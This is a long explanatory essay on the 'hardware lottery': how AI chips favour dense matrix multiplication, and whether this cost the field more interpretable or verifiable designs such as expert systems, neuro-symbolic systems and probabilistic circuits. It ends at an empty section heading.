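# Whether hardware decides which AI methods win, and which safety properties come with them

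## How chips favour some AI methods, and what that could mean for safety

An AI method wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, introduced the term in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. AI chips run some computations far more efficiently than others. Methods that rely on the efficient ones get more use, money and research, and after some years their lead can look like proof that they were better from the start.

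Today's leading AI systems are large neural networks. It is hard to see how such a network reaches an answer, and harder still to prove anything about what it will do. Some rival designs were easier to inspect or check. If they lost because of the chips of their day, the field may have given up some safety by accident, and different chips might help recover it. New chips won't help much if those designs lost because they were worse at the job.

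### What a neural network computes

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer has a table of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. To produce one output, the layer multiplies each input by the weight that connects it to that output, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

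A layer with D inputs and F outputs does D × F multiplications and about as many additions, but it applies the simple function only F times. If D is 8,000, that makes roughly 16,000 multiplications and additions for each use of the function. Nearly all of the work is therefore multiplying a list of numbers by a table of numbers. When the network handles many inputs together, the lists form a second table, and the work becomes dense matrix multiplication, which multiplies full tables in regular blocks and includes every entry whether or not it matters. The transformer, the design behind current language models, follows the same pattern. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* describes it as a sequence of matrix multiplications with small entry-by-entry operations in between.

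### What the chip provides

Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made for drawing video games. Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, has 132 processors, each with four tensor cores (Hazy Research, 2024). Tensor cores only multiply small, dense blocks of numbers, called matrices. Ordinary arithmetic units beside them handle all other calculations.

The two kinds of unit differ enormously in speed. The tensor cores together do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and Hazy Research puts the rest of the chip at about 60 trillion. A program that leaves the tensor cores idle can thus use about 6 percent of the machine at best. (NVIDIA itself lists 67 trillion 32-bit operations outside the tensor cores. It also advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations on them, but that number assumes a fixed pattern of zeros in the weights, and the dense figure is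 half of it.)

The H100 has 80 gigabytes of main memory, which can deliver 3.35 terabytes a second. The memory on the chip itself is much smaller and faster. A shared cache holds 50 megabytes and delivers about 12 terabytes a second. Each processor also has up to 227 kilobytes of its own, and these stores together deliver about 33 terabytes a second. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 gigabytes, so its weights have to be kept in main memory and moved to the arithmetic units each time the chip uses them.

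Google's AI chip, the TPU, has the same bias. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind researchers, describes the chip as a core specialised in matrix multiplication, attached to a stack of fast memory.

### The roofline rule

Whether a computation can use all that arithmetic depends on how much work it does with each number it fetches. Arithmetic intensity is the measure: the number of operations done for each byte moved from memory. The rule that follows from it, as OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool* states it, takes the lower of two ceilings:

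speed = min(peak arithmetic, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Engineers call this the roofline because its graph rises in a straight line and then goes flat. On the slope, the chip's speed is limited by how fast it receives data, and on the flat part by how fast it can do arithmetic.

How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* works through the case that matters most. Take a weight matrix with D rows and F columns and apply it to B inputs at once. The chip does 2BDF operations. At two bytes per number it reads 2DF bytes of weights and 2BD bytes of inputs, and writes 2BF bytes of results. Dividing gives

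intensity = BDF / (BD + DF + BF)

and when B is small next to D and F, the DF term swamps the others and the whole expression comes to about B. The intensity is simply the number of inputs that share each fetched weight. On an H100, 989 trillion operations a second divided by 3.35 trillion bytes a second is about 295, so the chip needs about 295 inputs at a time to run at full speed. (For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192, the exact formula gives 318.) With a single input, the same chip manages 3.35 trillion operations a second, a third of one percent of its peak. With 32 inputs it reaches about 11 percent.

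Nvidia's 2026 chip, Rubin, moves these numbers in two directions. The table uses the dense figures that NVIDIA gives for one Rubin GPU.

| | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations on tensor cores, trillions a second | 989 | 4,000 |
| 32-bit operations elsewhere, trillions a second | 67 | 130 |
| Main memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | 3.35 | 19.2 |
| Inputs needed for full speed at 16 bits | about 295 | about 208 |
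| Tensor-core speed as a multiple of the rest | about 15 | about 31 |

Memory has caught up slightly with computing speed, at least for 16-bit work, but the speed disadvantage of operations other than matrix multiplication has doubled. Nvidia also no longer focuses on 16-bit work. Rubin does 35,000 trillion dense operations a second on 4-bit numbers. A 4-bit weight takes half a byte, so the same calculation puts the break-even point for 4-bit work at about 456 inputs.

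Some tasks make it easier than others to process many inputs together. In training, thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) pass through the same weights together. When a model writes an answer, each token depends on the one before, so one user supplies one input at a time, and companies fill the chip by serving many users at once. A method that gives every input its own weights can't share them across inputs, so its intensity stays near 1 operation per byte at 16 bits, however many inputs arrive.

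A method can therefore fit the hardware badly by reusing too little of the data it fetches, or by needing operations that tensor cores don't do. Either problem can cancel out a theoretical advantage. For example, if a method needs a tenth of the operations of a dense network but runs at 5 percent of the chip's peak speed, while the dense network runs at 80 percent, the method takes 1.6 times as long. Google Cloud's *Scale a model on TPUs* warns that promising architectures "routinely fail", either because they cannot run efficiently at scale or because nobody put in the effort to make them do so. The guide gives no examples of such failures, but Google both designs chips and trains models on them.

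Even the transformer, the winning method, has parts that suit the chips badly. Its attention step, which relates each token to others, needs an exponential for every pair of tokens it compares. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) gives timings for Blackwell, the Nvidia generation before Rubin. For a block of 256 by 128 token pairs, the two matrix products take 2,048 clock cycles, and so do the exponentials. The products involve about 8.4 million multiply-and-add steps and there are only 32,768 exponentials, so one exponential takes as long as 256 multiply-and-adds.

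Good software hides much of this by running the two kinds of work at the same time, and Nvidia has since changed the chip. *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026) reports that matrix speed grew much more than exponential speed on Blackwell, so Nvidia doubled exponential speed in a refresh called Blackwell Ultra. The paper says Rubin then reached four times the Blackwell rate for 16-bit numbers. Rubin also has new circuitry for mixture-of-experts models, which are split into many dense sub-networks, with a router choosing only a few for each token. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*, this circuitry reduces the overhead of finding those sub-networks in memory. Designs that no customers use don't get changes like these.

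### Hooker's argument

Hooker begins with history, above all the decades before GPUs made neural networks practical, but her worry in 2020 was about future ideas. For most of the computer age, researchers used general-purpose processors that improved every year and didn't put unusual ideas at a particular disadvantage. Specialised chips do, because they pay off only if they are used for more than about three years, so designers optimise them for models that already make money. She cites figures of $30–80 million and two to three years to develop a new chip. AI researchers with a new idea have nothing like that to spend, so they reasonably treat the chip as fixed and work around it.

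Hooker's main modern example is the capsule network, a 2017 design for recognising images. Ordinary image networks are bad at handling rotated objects and the way parts make up a whole. A capsule is a small group of neurons that represents one such part, including its position and angle. Capsules in one layer predict the outputs of capsules in the next, and the network sends more signal to the capsules where those predictions agree, a procedure called routing by agreement. Drawing on a 2019 paper by Barham and Isard, Hooker reports that capsule operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors, but that performance "falls off a cliff" on GPUs and TPUs.

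The roofline rule suggests why. The network computes new routing strengths for each image over several rounds, so the chip cannot load them once and reuse them across a batch. Much of the remaining work consists of small operations that tensor cores don't perform.

The case shows that a chip can make an idea hard to try, but not that capsules would have won on chips that suited them better. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. *The Hardware Lottery* is strongest in explaining how hardware makes some ideas harder to try, and it mostly leaves open which ideas deserved to win.

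"The Hardware Lottery" also covers software, which can exclude an idea just as chips can. Hazy Research found that programs reach only about 63 percent of the H100's peak unless they use its newest matrix instructions, and the group lost three weeks to a misleading diagram in Nvidia's documentation. Its members were specialists working on the operation the chip does best. Someone with an unusual method has to write such code from scratch, with fewer people to ask.

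### The reply from the "bitter lesson"

The best-known opposing view comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He wrote that researchers keep building human knowledge into their systems, which helps for a while, until a simpler method that uses more computing power overtakes them. On this view, deep learning won on merit because, unlike its rivals, it turned more computation into better results.

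Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023) test Sutton's lesson against the history of machine translation in *First Tragedy, then Parse*. In 2005 Google showed that its translation system improved steadily with each doubling of the training text. Academic researchers spent the following years adding grammar and meaning to such systems, and saw gains on small datasets. When Google retired its system, it was still a lookup table of phrases, and none of the grammatical work had lasted. That is decent evidence for Sutton, because the linguistic methods were tried fairly at industrial scale and Google had good reason to keep whatever worked.

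Phrase tables made the best use of the computation available in machine translation until neural networks replaced them, a change that Saphra and colleagues attribute to new hardware. They advise researchers to follow the hardware, but also to keep exploring methods that might scale well on future machines.

Sutton's position overlaps with Hooker's because his rule favours methods that make the best use of computation, and in practice that means the computation people can buy. A method may gain a lot from matrix multiplication and little from other operations. Hooker and Sutton could agree on every winner so far, but they disagree about whether different chips would have produced different winners, and the historical record alone cannot settle that.

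### The dispute among chip architects in 2025 and 2026

Hardly any chip designers now deny that an AI method's fit with the hardware affects its success, and the debate has moved to what should be done about it. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) says it is obviously no coincidence that the most popular algorithms consist mostly of the operation GPUs do best.

In a post on the blog Computer Architecture Today, Google DeepMind engineers Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg give arguments for and against worrying about uniform hardware. On one side, if everyone uses the same kind of chip, improvements compound, ideas compete on equal terms, and the hardware lottery has in effect ended. Development is now planned around matrix multiplication, so the sensible course is to make that operation more efficient. On the other side, they point out that nobody has shown that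 every aspect of intelligence reduces to matrix multiplication. Returns to scale are also modest. They cite research in which doubling the computation improved a model's error measure by only about 5 percent. A field with only one kind of machine also doesn't find out what other kinds would make possible.

Their preferred remedy is to keep the specialised chip but make it more flexible, much as Nvidia once opened its graphics chips to scientific computing. Yazdanbakhsh (2025) makes the same case in the single-author paper *Beyond Moore's Law*, and accepts that flexibility would reduce efficiency somewhat. He also suggests that text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token, may be losing out at present. *Physics-based ASICs* recommends nearly the opposite approach, designing chips and algorithms for each other down to the lowest physical level available.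 That could give many more methods hardware that suits them, or it could produce chips even worse than today's at running methods they weren't designed for.

*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) draws a more careful conclusion from the hardware lottery. It argues that hardware changed which designs could become cheap and convenient enough to dominate research, and that the transformer fitted the hardware unusually well, but that this does not make the transformer a bad idea or the alternatives better. This seems right, and it means that the reasons each competing method lost need to be investigated separately.

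### Why a method loses

Saying that a method "lost because of the hardware" can mean quite different things. The difference matters in practice for safety because it determines what it would take to bring the method back.

One possibility is that a method fits current chips poorly by accident. Engineers could use today's technology to build a chip that runs the method well, but nobody has built it or written the software. A misfit of this kind shrinks once somebody does that work. Hooker predicted in 2020 that a few more generations of chips or software would correct the bias against unstructured sparsity, where the zeros in a weight matrix can fall anywhere, leaving no pattern for the chip to exploit. If a misfit is accidental, a government or a foundation could in principle pay to remove it, for roughly the price of a chip programme.

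Chips also favour some methods for a physical reason. On any chip, moving data is slower than computing with it. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, notes that cells of ordinary computer memory take tens of nanoseconds to respond, while a transistor switches in less than one. A method that jumps around in memory and uses each number once will therefore run slowly on a very wide range of machines. Matrix multiplication has succeeded partly because it reuses the data it fetches. Multiplying two tables of n by n numbers takes about 2n³ operations on only 2n² inputs, so the larger the tables, the more work the chip gets from each number. That ratio comes from the mathematics, though Nvidia chose how much of the chip to devote to tensor cores. The delay from moving data isn't set by physics alone, because it depends on where a design keeps its data, and it differs for a chip that holds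 all the weights right beside the arithmetic circuits.

The remaining possibility is that the method delivers less capability per operation, whatever chip it runs on. Researchers can test this by comparing methods at an equal number of operations instead of equal time or money. If the method is still behind, even a perfect chip would only run it faster, without raising its capability per operation. However, research effort also follows the hardware. A popular method has had thousands of people tuning it and a neglected one perhaps a dozen, so the neglected method's score is better read as a lower bound on what it can achieve.

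Most methods that lose out probably do so for a mix of these reasons. Capsule networks seem to have been held back partly by missing software and partly by the poor data reuse built into routing by agreement. Nobody knows how they would compare with other methods per operation if each had received equal effort.

### The safety properties at stake

"Safer" is too vague to test against hardware, but people who say that a losing design was safer repeatedly cite three narrower properties.

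- Interpretable internals. People can find the parts of a system that produce a behaviour, and can predict what will happen if they change those parts. In a neural network the thing to find is usually a circuit, the small set of neurons and connections that carries out one behaviour.
- Formal verifiability. Someone can prove, with a computer checking the proof, that the system or its output meets a stated specification. The proof covers every case within its terms, which no amount of testing can do, but it is only as good as the specification.
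- Readable reasoning. The system works towards its answer through steps that people can read, and the answer really depends on those steps. In language models the steps are the chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers. What threatens this property is opaque serial depth, meaning the longest run of step-by-step computation a model can do without passing through anything readable.

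A system can have one of these safety properties without the others. A language model might write a program that a proof checker certifies as correct, while nobody understands the model itself. The properties also differ in what they require of a chip. Small circuits are easier to find in a network with few connections, but the zeros in such a network's weights tend to be scattered and leave tensor cores idle. Proofs are easier for small systems with explicit rules. Readable reasoning depends on how much a model can work out before it has to write something down, which varies with the architecture.

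### Two claims to test

The worry about chips and safety rests on two claims, and either could be true without the other.

The first claim is that, among methods of similar promise, the one that runs closer to the chip's peak speed wins, and that it would not have won on different chips. A ranking that flips when the hardware or software changes would support this claim. A losing method that still lags when both methods use the same number of operations, even after a serious effort to improve it, would count against the claim.

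The second is that choosing a method for its speed also settles how far people can inspect or verify it. This could be wrong in two ways. Researchers might find ways to read or check the winning method, or train it into a more readable form, as they have tried to do with weight-sparse models. Or the losing method might be clear only because its systems are small. A system of fifty rules is easy to follow, but it is far from obvious that a system of five million would be.

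Capsule networks, the standard example of the hardware lottery, have not been through either test. A capsule that stands for a recognisable part of an object sounds easier to interpret than an ordinary neuron, but Hooker's case is about recognition and speed, and she does not measure whether people could follow what a large capsule network was doing.

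## Symbolic AI, from Lisp machines to neuro-symbolic accelerators

From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI research was symbolic. People wrote down facts and rules about a subject, and a program applied the rules to reach a conclusion. Because people can read these rules, symbolic AI looks like the clearest example of an inspectable design that lost to neural networks. It is a less clear example of the hardware lottery, because symbolic AI had the better machines for much of that time.

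### Machines built for logic

Hooker describes how the programming tools of the period suited symbolic work. Lisp and Prolog, the main languages of AI until the mid-1990s, handle logical expressions easily, and teachers expected students to master at least one of them. Researchers who wanted to build neural networks found both cumbersome and mostly wrote low-level code instead.

Symbolic AI also had its own computers. A Lisp program spends much of its time following pointers from one short list to the next and checking what kind of object it has found. Engineers at MIT designed the Lisp machine, a workstation whose circuits made those checks, and companies such as Symbolics sold versions of it in the 1980s. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) write that the "new low-cost AI machines" gave programmers a large display with windows and an environment in which they could work out what a program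 should do while writing it. Bobrow and his colleagues thought this style of programming suited applications with a small knowledge base that seldom changed.

Japan's government launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build parallel computers for logic programming. In the United States, Thinking Machines built the Connection Machine, which ran up to 65,536 very simple processors in parallel. Hooker counts both among the machines that favoured Lisp or Prolog and were poorly suited to neural networks. Neither changed the course of AI, and Thinking Machines went bankrupt after its early funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran out. A few chips for neural networks appeared in the 1990s but soon disappeared, because every new version needed custom silicon and no consumer market existed to pay for it.

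Symbolic AI could run without special machines. Rule-based programs consist mostly of tests and jumps, which ordinary processors handle well, and those processors kept getting faster. When the Lisp machine companies failed, their customers could move to cheaper general-purpose workstations. If the winning methods were decided only by how well they suited the available hardware, symbolic AI should have stayed ahead.

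### Neural networks and the arrival of GPUs

Most of the ideas behind deep learning were decades old before it took off. Backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust each weight, dates from 1963 in Hooker's account, and researchers reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. By 1989, researchers had used it to train convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Hooker attributes the delay largely to ordinary processors, which fetch data from memory through a single channel and run short of bandwidth when they multiply large matrices.

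Two experiments a year apart show what GPUs changed. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2012), Ranzato, Monga and colleagues trained a network with 1 billion connections on 10 million unlabelled images from the internet. Some neurons still learned to respond to faces, human bodies or cats. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores.

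In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) then got a similar result in a couple of days from three servers with four GPUs each. (Hooker gives four as the total, but that was the number per server.) Their network had 1.8 billion weights. Its best face neuron separated faces from other images with 88.2 percent accuracy, and its best cat neuron reached 73.0 percent, where guessing gives 64.7 percent. The Register (2013) put the cost of Google's equipment at about $1 million and the GPU system's at about $20,000.

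The original network ran inefficiently on GPUs. Each neuron took input from only a small patch of the image, so most entries in the weight matrix were zero, and the Stanford group's first code reached 300 billion operations a second on chips capable of more than a trillion. The group then altered the network so that whole blocks of neurons shared the same patch. The remaining weights now formed small dense matrices, and the main calculations ran at 702 to 885 billion operations a second, compared with 1,080 billion for a fully dense multiplication on the same chip. Coates and colleagues call the change to the network small, and it probably was, but they made it to suit the GPU.

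Google still got its result first, and it used ordinary processors. Its cluster of these processors also trained a mid-sized speech model in less than a tenth of the time that one GPU needed. But GPUs cut the price about fiftyfold, so a university group could afford such networks. More computation did not guarantee better results. When Coates and colleagues trained a network with 11.2 billion weights, its best neurons scored 86.5 percent for faces and 69.4 percent for cats, slightly worse than those of the smaller network.

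AlexNet, an image-recognition network from the University of Toronto, was the result that changed most minds. Its developers trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs in five to six days, using two gaming GPUs with 3 gigabytes of memory each. It won the 2012 ImageNet contest with an error rate of about 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up. GPU memory and training time limited the network's size, and removing any one of its five convolutional layers made it worse, so a smaller network that slower machines could have trained would have been less accurate. Hardware explains a good part of the delay, and the barrier was largely an accident of the market, since video game sales funded a parallel chip that neural network researchers could never have afforded to develop.

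AlexNet beat other systems that learned from data, not expert systems. Most of its competitors fed hand-designed image features into a statistical classifier. Expert systems, the main commercial form of symbolic AI, had fallen out of favour around 1990, some twenty years earlier. GPUs can explain why neural networks rose when they did, but something else must have caused expert systems to decline.

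### What went wrong with expert systems

An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. One of the most successful was XCON, first called R1, which the computer maker DEC used to turn customers' orders into complete, working configurations. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*, DEC first tried to write a conventional program for the job and failed. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy, and it saved the company an estimated $25 million a year.

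DEC's XCON was hard to keep up to date. It had 772 rules in 1980. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reports that it had grown to 6,200, and that about half of them changed every year. That is roughly 60 rules a week. XCON still worked satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to modify, so DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and began writing a successor in it. Wright (1993) gives a similar rate of change, 40 to 50 percent of the product knowledge each year, and says this made maintenance expensive.

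A faster computer would not have helped much with any of this. DEC ran XCON on general-purpose machines, and on any machine people would still have had to work out and write each new rule. XCON's knowledge base was neither small nor stable, so it failed both conditions that Bobrow and colleagues had set for quick, exploratory programming. A catalogue of computer parts changes unusually fast, and rules for a more settled subject would have been easier to maintain. But that only helps when the subject is also narrow, and most of what people now want from AI is neither narrow nor settled.

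Hardware may still have played an indirect part. A learning system replaces some of the work of writing rules with data and computation. Computation kept getting cheaper while specialists' time did not, so each new generation of chips made learning more economical compared with writing rules by hand. This is close to Sutton's argument, and it would apply to almost any kind of chip that got cheaper.

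### How readable were large rule bases?

XCON's individual rules were easy to read. One assigns a disk drive to two controllers when certain conditions hold, then records that the controllers belong together and that each supports one device. A hardware engineer could check this rule without knowing anything about AI.

Rules communicate through facts that they write to a shared working memory. This makes the system harder to follow, because the effect of a rule depends on what has run before it. In the 1980 version, about three rules could directly follow any given rule. At that rate, ten steps allow up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences, and the system later grew to eight times its 1980 size.

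XCON was interpretable in that an engineer could trace a bad configuration to the rules that produced it. Predicting the effect of a change seems to have been much harder, judging by DEC's decision to design a new language to make changes easier. Maintenance cost measures this difficulty only indirectly, because new products would have required some of the work however clear the rules were. Even so, XCON's large rule base was much less transparent than the small ones in textbooks. It was still far easier to inspect than a network with a billion weights, where a single weight means nothing to a reader.

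### Neuro-symbolic systems

Few researchers now try to build general AI from rules alone. Neuro-symbolic systems combine a neural network with a component that does logic or exact probability calculations. *REASON* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured six of these systems on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation GPU.

| System | Task | Share of runtime spent on logic and probability |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | Proving geometry theorems | 63.8% |
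| R²-Guard | Detecting unsafe content | 62.7% |
| GeLaTo | Writing text under constraints | 36.6% |
| Ctrl-G | Editing and filling in text | 63.9% |
| NeuroPC | Classifying images | 50.5% |
| LINC | Logical deduction from text | 34.8% |

The symbolic components take up a much larger share of the running time than of the arithmetic operations. In AlphaGeometry, the symbolic part does 19.3 percent of the operations but takes 63.8 percent of the time, so an average operation there takes about seven times as long as one in the neural part.

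A SAT solver shows why. This program looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, called clauses. One clause might require that either A is false or B is true. If the solver guesses that A is true, the clause forces B to be true, which may force further values through other clauses. If two clauses then require opposite values for the same variable, the solver has reached a contradiction. It works out which guesses caused the contradiction, goes back to change one, and adds a new clause so that it doesn't repeat the mistake.

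GPUs handle nearly every step of this badly. They run threads in groups of 32 that share one instruction at a time. This suits matrix multiplication, where all 32 threads do the same thing, but in a search one thread may find a forced value while its neighbour finds a contradiction. The GPU then has to run the two branches one after the other, leaving some threads idle.

Memory is the next obstacle. After each assignment the solver has to fetch the clauses that mention that variable, and these may lie anywhere in memory. It often follows a chain of pointers, so it can't start one fetch until the previous one has returned the address. The chip's caches hold recently used data and its neighbours, so they help little with this.

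Once a clause arrives, the solver only compares a few truth values, so its arithmetic intensity is very low and, by the roofline rule, its speed depends on memory. To trace the cause of a contradiction, the solver also has to process forced values in order, which limits how much it can do in parallel.

Wan and colleagues' measurements show all of these effects. The last column is for marginal probabilities, a calculation that probabilistic systems use constantly.

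| | Matrix multiplication | Logic | Marginal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of peak compute throughput | 96.8% | 14.7% | 35.0% |
| Threads doing useful work within a group | 96.3% | 54.0% | 59.3% |
| Fetches served by the nearest cache | 88.5% | 37.0% | 42.4% |
| Share of main memory bandwidth in use | 39.8% | 70.3% | 60.8% |

### The REASON accelerator

REASON, which Wan and colleagues published in January 2026, is a small coprocessor that sits beside a GPU. The GPU runs the neural network and passes its results to REASON through shared memory. While REASON works on the logic for one batch of inputs, the GPU starts on the next.

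A compiler first converts each logic or probability problem into a common form, a graph of simple operations. It removes parts that are redundant or hardly affect the result, which saves 31.7 percent of memory on average. It then splits the remaining operations until each has at most two inputs, so that they fit onto hardware arranged as trees. A value enters at the root of a tree and spreads to all its leaves, where the circuits check many clauses at once, and any forced values travel back up. For a tree with N leaves, this takes a number of steps proportional to log N, rather than N as on a single shared bus. Separate circuits track which clauses contain which variables, and when one clause is slow to arrive from memory, the chip processes other forced values waiting in a queue.

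The accelerator ran about 12 times as fast as the A6000 and 50 times as fast as the Orin NX, a small Nvidia module for robots and other devices. Its energy efficiency was 310 to 681 times that of the GPUs. Most of the speedup came from the hardware. On olympiad geometry problems, the software changes alone cut the Orin's runtime to 84 percent of the original, and adding the accelerator cut it to 2 percent. Accuracy changed by about one percentage point or less on all the tasks with reported accuracy.

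Wan and colleagues produced a full layout of the chip, but nobody has manufactured it. Its speed figures come from simulation, while the GPU figures come from real machines. The paper describes the speedups as end-to-end, which is hard to reconcile with its own measurements. On the A6000, Ctrl-G spends 36.1 percent of its time in the neural part. If everything else took no time, the whole task would run only 1 / 0.361, or 2.8, times as fast. The 12-fold gain therefore probably describes the reasoning part, unless the neural part also became much faster. Compared with the A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, REASON was only 1.6 times as fast but 268 times as energy-efficient, so the case for it is strongest in robots and other devices that run on little power.

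Still, the design takes up 6 square millimetres in an old 28-nanometre manufacturing process and uses about 2 watts. The A6000 takes up 628 square millimetres in a newer process and can draw 300 watts. If something that small can keep up, much of the GPU's disadvantage must be avoidable. Engineers can't remove the growth of the search itself, though. In the worst case, each additional variable doubles the work, so a chip 50 times as fast can handle only five or six more variables in the same time. Good solvers avoid the worst case on many practical problems by using better algorithms, which run on any machine.

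Faster logic does not make these systems more capable. AlphaGeometry solved 83 percent of its olympiad problems both before and after the changes that sped it up. Wan and colleagues report that neuro-symbolic systems beat language models of similar size at reasoning. But all six of their systems date from 2023 to 2025, and readers can learn little from the comparison about the much larger models that now lead the field.

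What people can inspect also depends on how the neural and symbolic parts are combined. AlphaGeometry's language model proposes extra points and lines, and the symbolic engine derives every step of the proof, so a bad proposal wastes time but doesn't make the proof wrong. In LINC, the language model translates ordinary sentences into logic, and a theorem prover works from the translation. If the translation is wrong, the prover correctly answers a different question from the one asked. Neither system makes the language model itself easier to inspect.

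### Probabilistic circuits

Logic is poorly suited to tasks like writing text, where many answers are possible and some are more likely than others. Probabilistic circuits are designed to keep calculations exact in that setting. A circuit is a network of three kinds of node. Input nodes give the probability of a single variable, product nodes multiply the results from the nodes below them, and sum nodes take a weighted average of those below them.

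Take a circuit for whether it rains and whether a road is jammed. It mixes two kinds of day. On 30 percent of days rain has a probability of 0.9 and a jam 0.8, and on the other 70 percent the figures are 0.1 and 0.2. The probability of both is

P(rain and jam) = 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.23

To get the probability of a jam whatever the weather, set both rain values to 1 and run the same calculation again:

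P(jam) = 0.3 × 1 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.38

Dividing the first result by the second gives the probability of rain on a day with a jam, about 0.61. The method stays exact even for circuits with billions of connections, as long as the branches under each product node share no variables and the branches under each sum node all cover the same variables. A language model gives an exact probability for the next token, but finding the exact probability that a given word appears within the next 20 tokens would require summing over an impractically large number of possible continuations.

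This exactness is closer to formal verifiability than to interpretability. We can compute exact answers to questions about a circuit's probabilities, though these may describe the world poorly. The circuit's internals are not necessarily readable, since the "kinds of day" in a large circuit are thousands of unnamed hidden states learned in training.

Probabilistic circuits used to run slowly on GPUs, but the causes were largely fixable. In *Scaling Tractable Probabilistic Circuits*, Liu, Ahmed and Van den Broeck (2024) profiled a circuit with about 150 million connections. The sum nodes took over 50 times as long as the product nodes, although an ideal program would have needed only 5.6 times as many memory reads for them. Most product nodes fed 256 sum nodes, and the GPU kept reloading the same values. Their software, PyJuice, groups the nodes into blocks, loads each block of values once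 and treats the connections between two blocks as a small dense matrix, which tensor cores can multiply. Coates and colleagues had reshaped their neural network in much the same way eleven years earlier.

One test used a hidden Markov model with 130 million connections. This type of circuit models a sequence as moves between a fixed set of hidden states. One pass through 60,000 training examples took 2.9 seconds in PyJuice, 91.6 seconds in the best earlier circuit software and 934.7 seconds in a specialised package. Circuits with irregular connections benefit less, and PyJuice's lead shrinks once more than 90 percent of the connections are removed.

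Speed improved the models a little. Researchers measure language models by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for each word, so lower is better. Liu and colleagues lowered an existing model's perplexity from 9.78 to 8.81 by retraining it for longer at the same size. Doubling the number of hidden states lowered it to 8.65.

### Does speed make circuits competitive?

The clearest test so far is in *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*, where Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025) also reduced the number of operations. A hidden Markov model with h hidden states needs about h² operations per token. They replaced its single large matrix with two layers of small dense blocks, which need about 2h^(3/2). At 262,144 states, this change reduces the number of operations by a factor of 256 and cuts training memory from 288 gigabytes to 65. They could then train a model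 with 524,288 states, while the dense version had reached only 32,768.

On text8, a test of predicting text letter by letter, this scored 1.57 bits per character, the best of any circuit. That beat a 2021 text diffusion model (1.61) but not a 2024 one (1.47). The results were much weaker on a billion-word benchmark, which uses whole tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192.

| Model | Perplexity | Seconds to write 128 tokens |
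|---|---|---|
| Dense hidden Markov model | 320.8 | 0.0026 |
| Hidden Markov model with Monarch matrices | 190.3 | 0.0095 |
| D3PM, a 2021 diffusion model | at most 137.9 | 1.82 |
| SEDD, a 2024 diffusion model | at most 40.2 | not given |

The improved circuit generates text about 190 times as fast as the 2021 diffusion model but predicts text worse. It also did worse on small images than neural models from 2018 and 2021. Zhang and colleagues call the language result a proof of concept, and circuits have received a tiny fraction of the effort devoted to neural networks, so these scores are a lower bound on what circuits can do. But slow execution can't explain the circuit's worse text predictions, since it is already faster than the diffusion model.

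*The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the gap between circuits and transformers to the structure of the models. A circuit predicts the next token by averaging a fixed set of token distributions, one for each hidden state. The average can't give a token a higher probability than the highest one it has in any of those distributions, and predicting language often requires near-certainty about one token out of 50,000. A transformer adds up scores and converts them into probabilities only at the end, so several moderate scores can combine into a very confident prediction.

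When Zhao and colleagues gave a hidden Markov model this kind of output, it roughly matched a two-layer transformer on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text. On a larger sample of Wikipedia, the change improved the model but left it behind the transformer. The change also gives up the exact sums over unseen words, which rely on the output being an average.

The other restriction is that most circuits combine words according to a fixed layout, whereas attention lets a transformer vary the combinations from sentence to sentence. On artificial copying tasks, a circuit whose layout matched the pattern in the data had an error of about 3.15, close to the transformer's 3.02. With the wrong layout, its error was about 6.29. Real text gives weaker evidence that a fixed layout hurts performance. On the Penn Treebank, transformers with a fixed layout scored 3.83 and 3.87, hardly worse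 than an ordinary transformer's 3.82.

A circuit can combine several layouts and still give exact answers. Zhao and colleagues prove that such circuits can compactly represent some functions that single-layout circuits cannot, but combined circuits are hard to train. A combined circuit did clearly better than a single one on artificial data, slightly better on a small set of airline queries and no better on the Penn Treebank. The gap may narrow if someone finds a better training method. For now, circuits seem to trail mainly because of the restrictions that make their answers exact, which a new chip would not remove.

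Circuits can be useful alongside a language model without matching it. In Ctrl-G, a language model writes the text, and a hidden Markov model calculates at each step how likely each possible next token is to lead to a text that meets the user's constraints. Wan and colleagues put a single task at more than five minutes on a desktop GPU, which is far too slow for someone editing a document. The constraints must be ones a program can check word by word, such as a required phrase or a length limit. The system can guarantee that the finished text contains the phrase, but not that the text is true.

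## Transformers against recurrent networks

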